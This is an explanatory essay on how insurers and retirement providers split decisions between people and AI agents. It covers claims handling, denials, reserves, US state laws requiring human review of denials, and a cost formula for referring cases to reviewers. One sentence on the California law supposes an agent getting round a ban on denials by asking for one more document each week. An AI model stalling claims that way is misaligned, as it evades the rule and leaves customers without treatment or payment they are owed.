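# Dividing Decisions Between People and AI Agents in Insurance and Retirement

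## Insurance and retirement decisions, and what an agent does in them

An insurer collects premiums and pays customers if a stated loss occurs. A retirement provider invests people's savings and pays them back as a pension or as withdrawals. Much of the daily work in both businesses consists of decisions about individuals, such as whether to cover a driver, pay a claim or release someone's savings. Underwriters, claims handlers, plan administrators and advisers make these decisions with considerable help from conventional software. Insurers have begun to test AI agents on the same work. An agent here is software, built on a language model, that plans steps, uses other programs as tools and can change records. People disagree about how a person and an agent should share a decision, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the decisions are and who pays when one goes wrong.

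### The decisions, and who bears an error

Underwriting means deciding whether to accept an applicant and what price to charge. For a standard car or home policy, software often produces the quote from rates that people approved beforehand. A commercial risk such as a factory usually goes to an underwriter. Roy and Singh (2026), who propose an AI system for this job, describe it as labour-intensive manual review of extensive documents. If the underwriter sets the price too low, the insurer loses money because it pays out more than it collected. An applicant who is overcharged or wrongly refused may never find out.

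Binding cover commits the insurer to pay for any loss that the policy covers from then on. Underwriters can bind cover, and so can salespeople and outside firms if the insurer has authorised them. If an insurer binds a risk it did not want and a loss occurs before it can cancel, it will usually have to honour the policy. Customers risk believing that they have cover when nobody has bound it.

When a loss occurs, a claims handler decides whether the policy covers it, whether the claim is honest and how much to pay. Overpayment costs the insurer money, while a customer whose claim is wrongly denied has to notice the mistake, complain and wait, perhaps just after a fire or an illness. Denied claims, refused applications and stopped benefits are all adverse decisions, meaning decisions against the customer.

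An insurer sets aside money, called reserves, for claims it has not yet paid. Handlers estimate the cost of individual claims, actuaries estimate the total (including losses that nobody has reported yet), and senior managers approve the figure. Reserves that are too low overstate the company's profit, and shareholders lose money when the company corrects them. In the worst case, the insurer fails and policyholders, who never see the reserves, do not receive all that it owes them.

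In a retirement plan, an administrator checks that a member has a right to a pension or a withdrawal, calculates the amount and pays it. If the money goes to an impostor, the member may have to fight to get it back. If the administrator pays a pensioner too much for years, the pensioner may face a demand to repay money already spent.

Retirement recommendations differ from all of these because the saver decides whether to follow the adviser. The decision may be when to stop work, where to move savings, or whether to buy an annuity, a contract that pays an income for life. The saver also bears most of the losses from bad advice, which can take twenty years to appear. Partly for that reason, the law makes many advisers and plan managers fiduciaries, people or firms legally required to act in the interest of those whose money or plan they handle.

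LIMRA, a research and trade association for life insurers, says in its *Executive Summary* of a white paper on agents that three of these decisions should stay with people "for the foreseeable future": reserve setting, authority to bind and coverage denials. It considers all three high-stakes and irreversible, though some are easier to reverse than others. An insurer can revise a reserve next quarter and overturn a denial on appeal. By then, however, the customer may have gone months without the repair or the treatment, a loss that the appeal may not undo.

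### How an agent differs from older automation

A rules engine applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as paying a claim if the policy is current and the claim is under a set amount. A predictive score is a number, such as the chance that a claim is fraudulent, that a statistical model computes from past data. A person or a rule then acts on it. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. None of these works out its own steps toward a goal.

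Suppose a vet's invoice is missing from a pet-insurance claim. A rules engine will stop or reject the claim. A fraud model will still return a score. A chatbot can tell the customer which document to send. An agent with the right permissions can search the company's mailbox, find the invoice under a mistyped policy number, attach it, correct the number and continue processing the claim.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a language model together with surrounding software, including a part called the harness. The model plans and reasons about the task. The harness turns the model's output into an action, such as a database query, and feeds the outcome back to the model as new input. This loop repeats, so the model can try a different approach when one fails. A company can also install an approval gate in the harness, which prevents the software from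 acting until an authorised person agrees.

Agents work in a loop, but so do chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out. What is new in an insurer's office is that a language model picks the next step in situations no programmer listed, and that step can change the system of record, the database the organisation treats as the truth about a policy, claim or account. A wrong entry there misleads every person and program that later relies on it, while a chatbot's wrong sentence misleads whoever reads it. LIMRA notes that a flawed conclusion becomes a flawed transaction when software acts on it.

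In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, drew a similar distinction in a talk to US state regulators. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), records the talk in the draft minutes of its *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). For predictive models, he said, the familiar questions are whether someone tested the model properly, whether it is fair and whether its performance is changing. For generative AI, which writes or summarises, there is also the question of whether anyone can trust the output. For agents, the questions also include what the system can reach, what it records, where a person steps in, and whether anyone can stop or reverse an action. The risks accumulate, since an agent may rely on a predictive score and on generated text as well as its own permissions. But Imsirovic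 warned against treating these categories as a ranking of danger, because a pricing model that affects every customer may matter more than an agent that looks up answers for staff.

Imsirovic told the regulators that insurers are mostly still piloting agents, usually in lower-stakes roles such as answering common questions or helping with research. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, covered 347 companies in 25 countries and found nearly two-thirds using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that only 84 of the 957 uses in the survey involved agents, 49 of them facing customers and 35 in the back office. These counts are already somewhat old, since EIOPA published the survey in February 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the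 Back Office at Insurance Giants* reports that insurers are testing underwriting agents that read brokers' submissions, check them against outside data and flag gaps before a human underwriter makes the final decision.

The tools that developers build for agents have changed faster. Imsirovic cited a review by the UK AI Security Institute with the Bank of England of more than 177,000 agent tools built over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that let an agent make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures cover developers in general, so they are much better evidence of what insurers could now connect to an agent than of what they have connected.

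### Two meanings of "in the loop"

The word "agent" can be confusing here because in insurance it has long meant a person who sells policies. ThinkAdvisor's *The Rise of Human AI Teams in Life Insurance* (2025), for example, reports a 90% failure rate among new agents, meaning salespeople. American insurance law often calls such a person a producer, which is the clearer term when the discussion also includes software agents.

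"Agent-in-the-loop" is no clearer. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a system at Airbnb in which the agents are human support staff. While serving customers, forty of them compared pairs of AI-drafted replies, recorded whether they would use one, and flagged missing knowledge. Airbnb then used their answers to retrain its models. A broader definition suits insurance and pensions better, in which an agent-in-the-loop system is a decision process run by an organisation, with an agent doing some of the steps and people doing the others.

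"Human-in-the-loop" is the phrase companies use most, but it covers different arrangements. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, observed that who these humans are and what the loop is remain "up for grabs". Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, distinguish two arrangements by who controls the decision. In one of their examples, a video service's software chooses what to show and people occasionally correct it. This is human-in-the-loop in the strict sense, because the software controls the decision. In the other, a physician prescribes steroids for a knee injury, and the software warns her that the patient has diabetes. She may change the prescription or decide that the pain matters more. They call this AI-in-the-loop, because she makes the decision and would go on practising without the software.

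*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) applies the distinction to agents, as groundwork for an approval system that runs separately from the agent's own program. When the person decides and AI assists, the paper locates the risk in how people read and use the output. One such risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when evidence at hand contradicts it. When the agent drives and a person steps in at set points, the risk comes more directly from what the agent does, through wrong actions, bias, or failures under uncertainty. An insurer can judge a driving agent largely by its accuracy, but has to judge an assistant by whether the underwriter decides better with it than without it.

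Cheng and Cheng also argue that systems tend to move from one arrangement to the other. A company starts with an assistant and then lets it act, and the person goes from working continuously to intervening when risk, uncertainty or policy calls for it. Cases then pass between agent and person in handoffs, which can go in either direction. A handoff is a referral when the agent sends a person a case it has left undecided. A reviewer is a person who checks or decides a case that an agent has prepared.

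One job can include both arrangements. Natarajan and colleagues describe them as nested, with automation suited to a narrow, well-defined task and a person with an assistant suited to the wider decision around it. In finance, they would automate the flagging of suspicious transactions, have people confirm the flags, and leave the choice of an investment strategy to a human adviser.

Insurers rarely say which arrangement they mean. Imsirovic told the NAIC working group that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about governance is "a human is in the loop", mostly in conversation and with little documentation. *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*, from the German insurer Allianz, gives a similar assurance that employees remain the final decision-makers, but it also describes German pet insurance in which software reads the invoice and pays automatically, while staff check samples. *For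 People. For Pets. For Trust*, also from Allianz, reports that 49.7% of those pet claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. Insurers call this straight-through processing, which means deciding and completing a case with no person involved. The assurance has some substance, because customers can still reach a human and staff can overrule the software, but no employee made a decision on about half the claims before payment.

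### One small claim, stage by stage

Describing this more exactly requires smaller units than "the decision". *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) splits any action that changes a company's situation into stages. A trigger starts the action. A decision follows, which may set off smaller decisions, and execution then makes the change. Optional controls can follow the decision, the execution or both. At each stage, the person or the AI system may be in charge, or the two may share the work. The paper's examples come from manufacturing, on paint inspection and the siting of a factory, but the stages fit an insurance claim with little adjustment.

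Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, published in November 2025, gives an example of an insurance claim handled by AI agents and a person. A storm cuts the power to a home in Adelaide for 20 hours, and the owner, Laura, loses AUD 250 worth of food. When she submits a claim online, a planner agent starts the work. A coverage agent checks her policy, a weather agent confirms the storm, a fraud agent looks for warning signs and a payout agent works out the amount. A cyber agent monitors data security throughout. An audit agent then summarises the other agents' conclusions and passes the file to a claims professional, who makes the payment decision. The file reaches that person less than five minutes after Laura submits her claim.

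So the agents make several small decisions in this claim, and a person decides whether to pay it. The handler's approval is a control between decision and execution, since no money moves without it. Allianz's own accounts suggest another way to divide the same claim. *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (March 2026) says that potential rejections in the Australian system go to experienced handlers, but it does not repeat the earlier statement that a person decides every payout. Both statements may well be true of the same system. Taken alone, though, the later one would also fit a system that pays Laura with no person involved and requires a handler only to reject her claim. Full automation, as in the German pet-insurance system, would go a step further.

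| Stage | A handler decides every payout | A handler decides only proposed rejections | Software decides and staff check samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Laura files; the planner agent starts work | Same | Same |
| Decision | Agents recommend an amount; a handler decides | Agents approve payouts; a handler decides any rejection | Agents decide; uncertain cases go to a person |
| Execution | Payment waits for the handler | Approved payouts go out at once; denials wait for the handler | Payouts go out at once |
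| Control | A person checks before any money moves | A person checks before any denial; managers compare results later | Staff check some cases after payment |

A company can divide responsibility by case, giving agents the claims under AUD 500 and people the rest. It can also divide it by stage, giving agents the fact-finding in every claim and people the final decision, or combine the two. A check can prevent a mistake only if it happens before the decision is carried out. A later check can still find the mistake, which is enough when someone can correct it.

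Marx and colleagues would decide how much to hand over to an agent by asking whether the problem is routine, how severe the consequences are, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. Laura's claim suits an agent about as well as any insurance decision could, because it is routine and small, with a clear goal and few possible solutions. Advice on when to retire is close to the other extreme, since the saver may be unclear about the goal and the consequences can last for life.

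Most of the argument is about the cases in between and whether a person's approval does what companies claim. One view is that people should make every consequential decision, with agents gathering facts and preparing the file. Another is that agents should decide routine cases and refer unusual ones to people. A third is that approving cases one at a time is weak protection, and that companies should rely more on limiting what agents can do and on checks across many cases.

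## The view that people should make every consequential decision

On this view, agents prepare the file, but a person decides whenever the outcome is hard to undo or goes against the customer. Its supporters include a life insurers' trade association, actuaries, doctors' groups, state legislators from both American parties and at least two large insurers. Some want a person to approve every payment, while others want a person to decide only the refusals, which costs much less and is easier to defend.

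### How LIMRA would choose the work

LIMRA, the trade association, has announced a white paper for October 2026 aimed at life and annuity executives who have to decide which jobs to give to AI agents. An industry subcommittee developed the paper. LIMRA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools and Resources* lists only the executive summary so far, but it contains the main proposals.

Before anyone builds an agent, LIMRA wants the process that the agent would run to pass five gates. The summary gives only a label for each, but the labels are fairly easy to interpret:

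- Non-deterministic execution: the steps vary from case to case, so a fixed script could not do the job.
- Judgment-based output: the result depends on weighing evidence and not just on looking up a value.
- Reversibility: someone can undo the action if it turns out to be wrong.
- Measurable success: the company can tell whether the agent is doing the job well.
- Data readiness: the records are good enough for software to act on without a person tidying them first.

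A process has to pass all five gates. LIMRA warns against scoring them instead, because excellent data could then make up for irreversible mistakes in a senior manager's favourite project. It blames most failed pilots on errors companies make before they build anything, such as picking the wrong process.

LIMRA sees the best uses for agents in work that takes many steps and a good deal of judgment, as long as somebody can reverse the result. An agent could therefore read 300 pages of medical notes on a disputed claim and draft a conclusion, but it could not send the denial. A rules engine can already do simple work, and more predictably than an agent would.

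LIMRA also requires three controls on every agent in live use. Staff must have a kill switch, backed by circuit breakers that stop the agent automatically, for example if its payments exceed a daily limit. The company must keep a log of the agent's actions that nobody can alter and that auditors can search. A person must approve any irreversible or regulated action.

The approval requirement does not make clear which decisions it covers or what the person approving them must do. Insurance law governs how companies pay claims as well as how they refuse them, so on a literal reading a person would have to approve even a payment as small as Laura's AUD 250 for spoiled food. LIMRA probably does not intend this, because it also expects agents to absorb surges in volume without a matching rise in staff. Approving a decision is also different from making it. A handler who clicks "approve" on an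 agent's draft denial has satisfied the control, but LIMRA wants denials to remain "human-owned", which suggests that the handler should reach the conclusion herself. Legislators have had to be more precise about whether a person must make a decision or only approve it.

### Four decisions compared

Supporters of this view cite four considerations, though seldom all at once. LIMRA stresses whether anyone can reverse the decision. Doctors and legislators talk more about harm to the customer and about discretion, which is how far the right answer depends on details that no rule anticipates. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's law on AI in health insurance, argued that "an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs" (The Almanac, *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims*, 2024). Actuaries emphasise duty, because someone has to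 put their name to the result. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) advises executives to treat AI as "a tool, not an author of record".

| Decision | Can someone undo it? | Harm to the customer if it is wrong | Discretion | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying AUD 250 for spoiled food | Largely, and the insurer can afford to write it off | Very little | Little | The insurer |
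| Refusing an operation as medically unnecessary | On appeal, perhaps too late | Severe | A great deal | A clinician, in some states |
| Binding cover on a factory | Only for losses that have not happened yet | Usually modest, since the insurer pays | A great deal | An authorised underwriter |
| Setting a reserve | Yes, at the next valuation | Remote, unless the insurer fails | A great deal | An actuary and senior managers |

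Under all of these tests, an agent could pay Laura's food claim, but a person should decide about the operation.

Reserves are a harder case. An insurer can revise them, so accountability is a better reason than irreversibility for keeping the decision with people. In the United States, an actuary signs an opinion on the insurer's reserves for the regulator, and the Society of Actuaries Research Institute wants a human in the loop for reserve analyses, pricing and capital results. It suggests imagining that an auditor asks why anyone should trust a figure, and checking what evidence the team could offer besides the AI's output. Without such evidence, the actuary cannot defend the figure she signed for.

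If an AI agent binds cover on a factory that is a bad risk, most of the loss falls on the insurer, so the insurer has good reason to be careful without outside pressure. Customers have little reason to object if it lets an agent bind small, standard risks up to a limit. Of the three decisions LIMRA reserves for people, coverage denial is the only one where the person harmed by a mistake has no say in how carefully the company guards against it, and it is also the one where legislators have acted.

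### Software may approve, but only a person may deny

Insurers are better placed to catch a wrongful payment than customers are to catch a wrongful denial. Some legislators have responded with a rule under which software may approve a request but only a qualified person may deny it.

Customers can appeal denied claims, but so few do that the right to appeal does not make denials reversible in practice. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) quotes Becker citing data from the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy research group, that US health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. These numbers are old, and they don't measure how many denials were wrong. Some people presumably did not appeal because the insurer was right or the sum was small.

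California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, according to the law firm Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. It covers health plans and health insurers that use software to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. California already required a clinician to make refusals based on medical necessity, as the California Assembly explained in its analysis of the bill. SB 1120 added rules for software. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an archive copy, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide instead.

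The statute also requires the clinician to decide "by reviewing and considering the requesting provider's recommendation", the patient's clinical history where applicable, and "individual clinical circumstances". When a plan refuses a request, it must give the patient's doctor the name of the professional responsible and a direct telephone number. A health plan that wilfully violates these provisions commits a crime, according to the bill's digest (California Legislature, 2025).

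Including "delay" was sensible. An agent could otherwise ask for one more document each week and never technically refuse anything.

But California's wording does not quite match the asymmetric rule. The same paragraph reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which covers finding that a patient needs an operation as well as finding that she does not. Read strictly, it would also bar software from approving such requests by itself. Elsewhere, however, the statute refers to approvals by ordinary plan personnel and reserves only denials and modifications for clinicians. A plan that wants to automate approvals can reasonably argue that the statute allows it, but that argument might not succeed.

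Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, a health insurer's medical director must "individually review the denial" before the insurer can refuse a claim as medically unnecessary. The same applies to refusing prior authorisation, which is the insurer's agreement to cover a treatment in advance. In each review the director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

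The Arizona Medical Association, which introduced the bill, celebrated it as a restriction on AI in *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims*, but the enacted text never mentions AI. An earlier version, summarized by the Arizona House of Representatives, would have banned the use of AI in any denial involving medical judgment. The final wording is broader in that it also prevents a director from simply adopting the recommendation of a nurse or a rules engine. However, the word "solely" makes it weaker, because the director can still give an agent's recommendation a great deal of weight. The law also has no equivalent of California's ban on delay.

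Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have extended the idea beyond medicine to most kinds of insurance, including home, car and workers' compensation. Its sponsor, Hillary Cassel, said in WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025), "No Floridian should ever have a claim denied based solely on an automated output." Hospital and doctors' groups supported her, and insurers' groups opposed her. The House passed the bill on 5 March 2026, but it died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

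The Florida bill was stricter than either statute about what the person has to do. Before denying or reducing a claim, a qualified professional would have had to analyse the facts and the policy "independently of any artificial intelligence system", check the accuracy of the system's output, and conclude that the claim was not payable. The insurer would also have had to record who decided, when and on what basis. A medical director in Arizona can start from an agent's draft and test it, whereas a Florida handler would have had to redo the analysis without the draft. This would protect better against automation bias, at least in theory, but would give up much of the time the agent saved on these claims.

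### What Allianz and Swiss Re have built

Some insurers already work along these lines, and nearly all the figures on the results come from the insurers themselves.

Allianz launched Project Nemo, the system in Laura's example, in July 2025. In November 2025, Allianz reported an 80% reduction in the time to process and settle a claim. Allianz put the earlier wait at four days or more in that report and at around seven days in March 2026, but both accounts put the new wait at a day or less. The comparison site Canstar has given the system an innovation award, but the trade report *Canstar salutes Allianz's 'smart tech' for food spoilage claims* attributes the 80% figure to Allianz, so the award does not independently confirm it.

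The agents finish in five minutes, but customers still wait hours or a day for a settlement, so nearly all of the remaining wait must come afterwards, while the claim sits in a handler's queue or the payment goes through. The human step probably accounts for much of that wait, although most of the original delay has gone. Allianz's fully automated pet claims in Germany also take a few hours to pay in simple cases, which suggests that removing the handler might not save Laura much time. The comparison is rough, since the countries and the claims differ.

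Neither account covers how often Nemo's handlers disagree with the agents, or how many rejected claims should have been paid. Without those figures, nobody outside Allianz can tell whether the handlers improve on the agents' recommendations or merely follow them.

Allianz describes the same division of labour for Insurance Copilot, a tool that makes recommendations to claims handlers, who verify the information and decide on coverage and payment. The tool is partly meant to help Allianz avoid unnecessary payouts by flagging things that a handler might miss. This makes the handler's independence more important, because some of the reasons it flags for paying less will be bad ones. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* adds that another part of the group, Allianz Partners, cut claims processing from days to minutes with people "involved in oversight". PYMNTS is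 repeating a World Economic Forum article, and oversight does not necessarily mean that people made any of the decisions.

Swiss Re's ClaimsGenAI leaves more to people. The company's corporate insurance arm handles over 40,000 claims a year, and one loss can produce thousands of documents. The tool sorts them, extracts useful data, and flags signs of fraud or of a third party who should bear the cost. Specialists then examine the flagged claims. The tool is closer to an assistant than to an agent because it takes no action on the claim.

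Swiss Re's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims* reports that the tool raised over 1,000 alerts about possible irregularities in the year after its launch in mid-2024. It also found hundreds of chances to recover money that handlers had missed. If each alert concerned a different claim, the tool flagged about one claim in forty, few enough that a specialist team could plausibly examine them with care. Swiss Re says it turned a "significant share" of the alerts into savings but doesn't give the figure. The remaining alerts include an unknown number that wrongly flagged honest customers, and only human review protected those customers from a refusal.

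Some companies may keep people in charge because of regulation rather than conviction. On a panel reported by the software company SAS, Andrea Pohlman of Allianz spoke of the "human in the lead", while Adolfo Lopez of the bank JPMorgan Chase said: "The technology is there. But it's the regulations that constrain us." If many insurers privately agree with Lopez, current practice is weak evidence that human decisions work better, and that practice could change quickly if the law did.

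### Cost, delay and the reply

The obvious objection is that people are slow and expensive, and that customers with simple cases pay for protection they don't need. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the software vendor CureIS Healthcare, reports that US health insurers process more than 5 billion payment claims a year. If a person spent five minutes on each, the work would take over 400 million hours, or about 200,000 people working full time. Knight calls manual decisions on every claim "unrealistic", which is hard to dispute at this scale.

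Delay matters as much as cost. Before Nemo, customers with spoiled food waited for days because storms also wreck roofs, and Allianz's handlers reasonably dealt with those claims first. Requiring a handler for every payout keeps part of that delay, and the queue is longest just after a disaster, when people most need the money.

Actuaries have also made this objection, although some in their profession support the view. A study by Australia's Actuaries Institute, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Agentic AI*, argues that "human review of every interaction would defeat the purpose", because companies use agents to handle volume. The institute would rely more on accessible ways to dispute a decision and on stronger quality assurance. It accepts that a steady error rate produces more errors as volume rises, so it wants closer statistical monitoring than companies needed when people did the work.

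This is a good argument against having a person review every payment. It is a much weaker argument against the asymmetric rule, which lets software pay straightforward claims at once. If insurers wanted to refuse one claim in ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, reviewing those refusals for five minutes each would take about 20,000 people at Knight's volume. That is still a lot of people, but no longer an absurd number for an industry of that size. Florida's drafters accepted the same logic and amended their bill to make clear that a person had to review only denials, partial denials and reduced payments. Knight proposes something similar, with automation for clear cases and a person for consequential ones.

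The appeal figures that Becker cited also count against the institute's preference for dispute resolution. If fewer than one denied customer in 500 appeals, even an excellent appeals system will miss most wrongful denials. A check before the denial doesn't depend on the customer noticing a mistake. Appeals might become more common if agents helped customers file them, but a rule made today has to work for customers who don't appeal.

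Some honest customers would still wait under the asymmetric rule. If the weather data has no record of Laura's power cut, the agents cannot approve her claim, and she waits with everyone else whose claim looks doubtful. That seems acceptable, since the alternative is an immediate refusal that she would have to fight. A deadline can limit the wait. California gives health plans five business days for most decisions about current or future treatment once they have the information they need, or at most 72 hours when the patient faces a serious and imminent threat.

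Nobody seems to know what the rule would cost. The Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026) calls the effect on insurers "indeterminate", and the Arizona Legislature reports that its budget office could not estimate the impact of House Bill 2175. The cost depends largely on how thorough the reviews are. A medical director who spends 30 seconds on each denial costs very little and probably protects very few patients, while one who reads the whole record might take half an hour. Insurers pay for that time and patients get most of the benefit, so insurers have an incentive to keep reviews short.

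## The view that agents should decide routine cases

If careful review is scarce, supporters of this view would have an insurer reserve it for the files where a person is most likely to change the outcome. The agent completes clear cases itself and refers the rest to a person, within limits that people set beforehand. The strongest form of the view lets the agent make clear refusals as well as clear payments, which conflicts with the rule that only a person may deny a claim.

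Jack Krantz, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, argues that insurers using agents now have to ask what limits an agent should work within, rather than whether a person should approve each decision. Most insurers are still piloting agents and have probably not moved that far, but his argument fairly describes what supporters want.

Supporters of this view say that people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Lemonade is an American insurer that sells mainly through chatbots. Its *Shareholder Letter* for the end of 2025 reports that the average cost of handling a pet claim fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025. The company also added 1.2 million customers from late 2022 while its headcount fell by 6%. Lemonade credits AI, although a company growing this fast would spread its fixed costs over more claims anyway.

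Two handlers can read the same file and reach different answers. Software that applies fixed rules doesn't have this problem, but a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so an insurer would have to test whether its agent is more consistent than its staff.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has reached a decision and can either carry it out or refer it to a reviewer. Whether the referral is worthwhile depends on six quantities:

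- *p* is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong.
- *L* is the cost of that error if nobody corrects it.
- *d* is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils.
- *M* is the cost of a spoiled decision.
- *c* is the cost of the review, including any delay.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p·L. If it refers the case, the company pays c whatever happens. The reviewer misses some errors, which leaves an expected loss of p·(1−d)·L, and turns some right decisions into wrong ones, which adds (1−p)·f·M. Referral is cheaper when

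p·L > c + p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·M

which simplifies to

**p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·M**

The left side is the harm that a review can be expected to prevent. The right side is the cost of the review plus the harm it does by changing correct decisions. Solving for p shows that a case should go to a person when the error rate is above (c + f·M) ÷ (d·L + f·M).

The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957), who worked on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, where the machine declines to guess. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credit Chow's 1970 paper with the standard rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from a prediction exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. This is the inequality above with a perfect reviewer (d = 1 and f = 0). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju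 (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for language-model agents, which should act only when their chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L.

But human reviewers make mistakes too, and they handle some cases better than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which software learns when to pass a case to a person based partly on how well that person will handle it. The paper proves that the older approach is a special case of this method, in which the person's expected loss never varies. Its example is a program that is bad at recognising a type of melanoma without pigment. The program would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide, even when its confidence is low.

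Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, allow the costs to vary with the case and with the expert's answer. They show that when review is free and all errors cost the same, a case should go to the person whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the software. This can be true of a particular case even if the software is more accurate on average, because the person may know something the software doesn't. For example, a claims handler can telephone the customer.

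*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that can pass its work to a more reliable senior. If the senior decides afresh and is right with probability q, the agent should refer a finished decision when its own chance of being right is below q − c/L. The formula above gives the same answer with d = q, f = 1 − q and M = L. So an agent that is 96% sure of a decision, and whose confidence is accurate, should never refer it to a senior who is right 95% of the time, however much money is at stake.

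### A $400 claim and a $60,000 denial

This example assumes that a review costs $40, which could be half an hour of a reviewer's time at $80 an hour. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which uses a similar rule for moderating online content, also calculates the cost of a review as time multiplied by an hourly rate. The $40 and the other figures below are illustrative. The last column assumes that a spoiled decision costs as much as a missed error.

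| Agent's proposed decision | Cost of an error | Reviewer corrects every error | Reviewer corrects half | Reviewer corrects half and spoils 1 right decision in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a small claim | $400 | Refer above 10% | Refer above 20% | Refer above 22% |
| Refuse a disability benefit | $60,000 | Refer above 0.07% | Refer above 0.13% | Refer above 2.1% |

If a $400 payment has a 10% chance of error, the expected loss without review is $40, the same as the cost of a review that catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the expected loss without review must be $80 for the review to break even.

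With a perfect reviewer, an agent could refuse the disability benefit by itself only if it were wrong less than once in 1,500 cases. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about disputed medical evidence. In practice, the rule is therefore almost the same here as the view that people should make every consequential decision, and the two sides disagree mainly about cases where less is at stake and the evidence is clearer.

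In the last column, however, where reviewers spoil one right decision in a hundred, the threshold for the small claim barely changes but the disability threshold rises about sixteenfold, because wrongly awarding $60,000 cancels out much of the benefit of catching wrongful refusals. Someone who thinks a disabled person's lost income matters more than the insurer's overpayment would use a smaller M, and the threshold would fall again.

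Under this rule, if reviewers catch half the errors, a $40 review is never worthwhile for an error that costs less than $80, even when the agent is almost certainly wrong. If agents prepare files so well that a review costs only $10, the threshold for the small claim with a perfect reviewer drops from 10% to 2.5%, so good preparation is a reason to refer more cases unless the agent's error rate also falls.

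After a storm, an insurer may not have enough reviewers for every case that passes the test, so it has to rank the cases. The natural way is by p·d·L ÷ c, the harm prevented per dollar of review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were deliberately wrong, and only 144 could be checked. Ranking answers only by how likely they seemed to be wrong selected almost as many wrong answers as ranking by the value of review. But the available evidence could correct only about 43 of the errors it selected, compared with about 102 for the ranking by review value.

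The test used no human reviewers and counted an error as corrected if the source data supported a definite repair. The better ranking also left more of the severe errors unchecked, because they were harder to repair. An insurer that copied this ranking without adapting it would send reviewers mistyped invoices before disputed diagnoses.

All these calculations need a value for p, which is the hardest one to get. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small language model to apply the cost rule to tasks such as predicting whether hotel guests would cancel. The model made the right choice in practically every test when its instructions included an accuracy figure for the prediction. Without the figure, it produced unfounded estimates and its score fell to about 84%. A company can easily do the arithmetic in ordinary code, outside the model. To estimate p, *LLM Performance Predictors* trains a separate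 model to estimate whether the language model's answer is correct, then chooses the threshold using cases held back from training. This method at least avoids relying on the agent's own assessment of its work.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula treats every cost alike, no matter who pays it. An insurer loses $400 when an agent wrongly pays $400, but when the agent wrongly refuses a $60,000 benefit, the insurer keeps the money unless the claimant appeals. Suppose one claimant in 500 does, roughly the appeal rate that Becker cited for American health insurance. The insurer's expected repayment is only $120, and the threshold with a perfect reviewer rises from 0.07% to 33%, even before counting the money the insurer keeps in the other 499 cases. Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity make wrongful denials more expensive for the insurer, but if it counts only its own losses, it will still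 refer far too few denials.

So L has to include the customer's loss, and somebody other than the insurer's finance department probably has to insist on it. The number is hard to choose because a month without treatment has no obvious monetary value. Franc and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of abstaining is difficult to set when it is in different units from the cost of an error, and they describe two alternatives. An insurer could fix the highest error rate it will tolerate among automated decisions and automate as many as that allows. Or it could fix the share of cases it will automate, perhaps because it has a certain number of staff, and make those decisions as accurate as possible. They prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of policy, which is to act below some level of expected loss and refer above it. The alternatives still require a value judgment, because a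 manager who tolerates one wrong refusal in 200 has decided how much wrong refusals matter.

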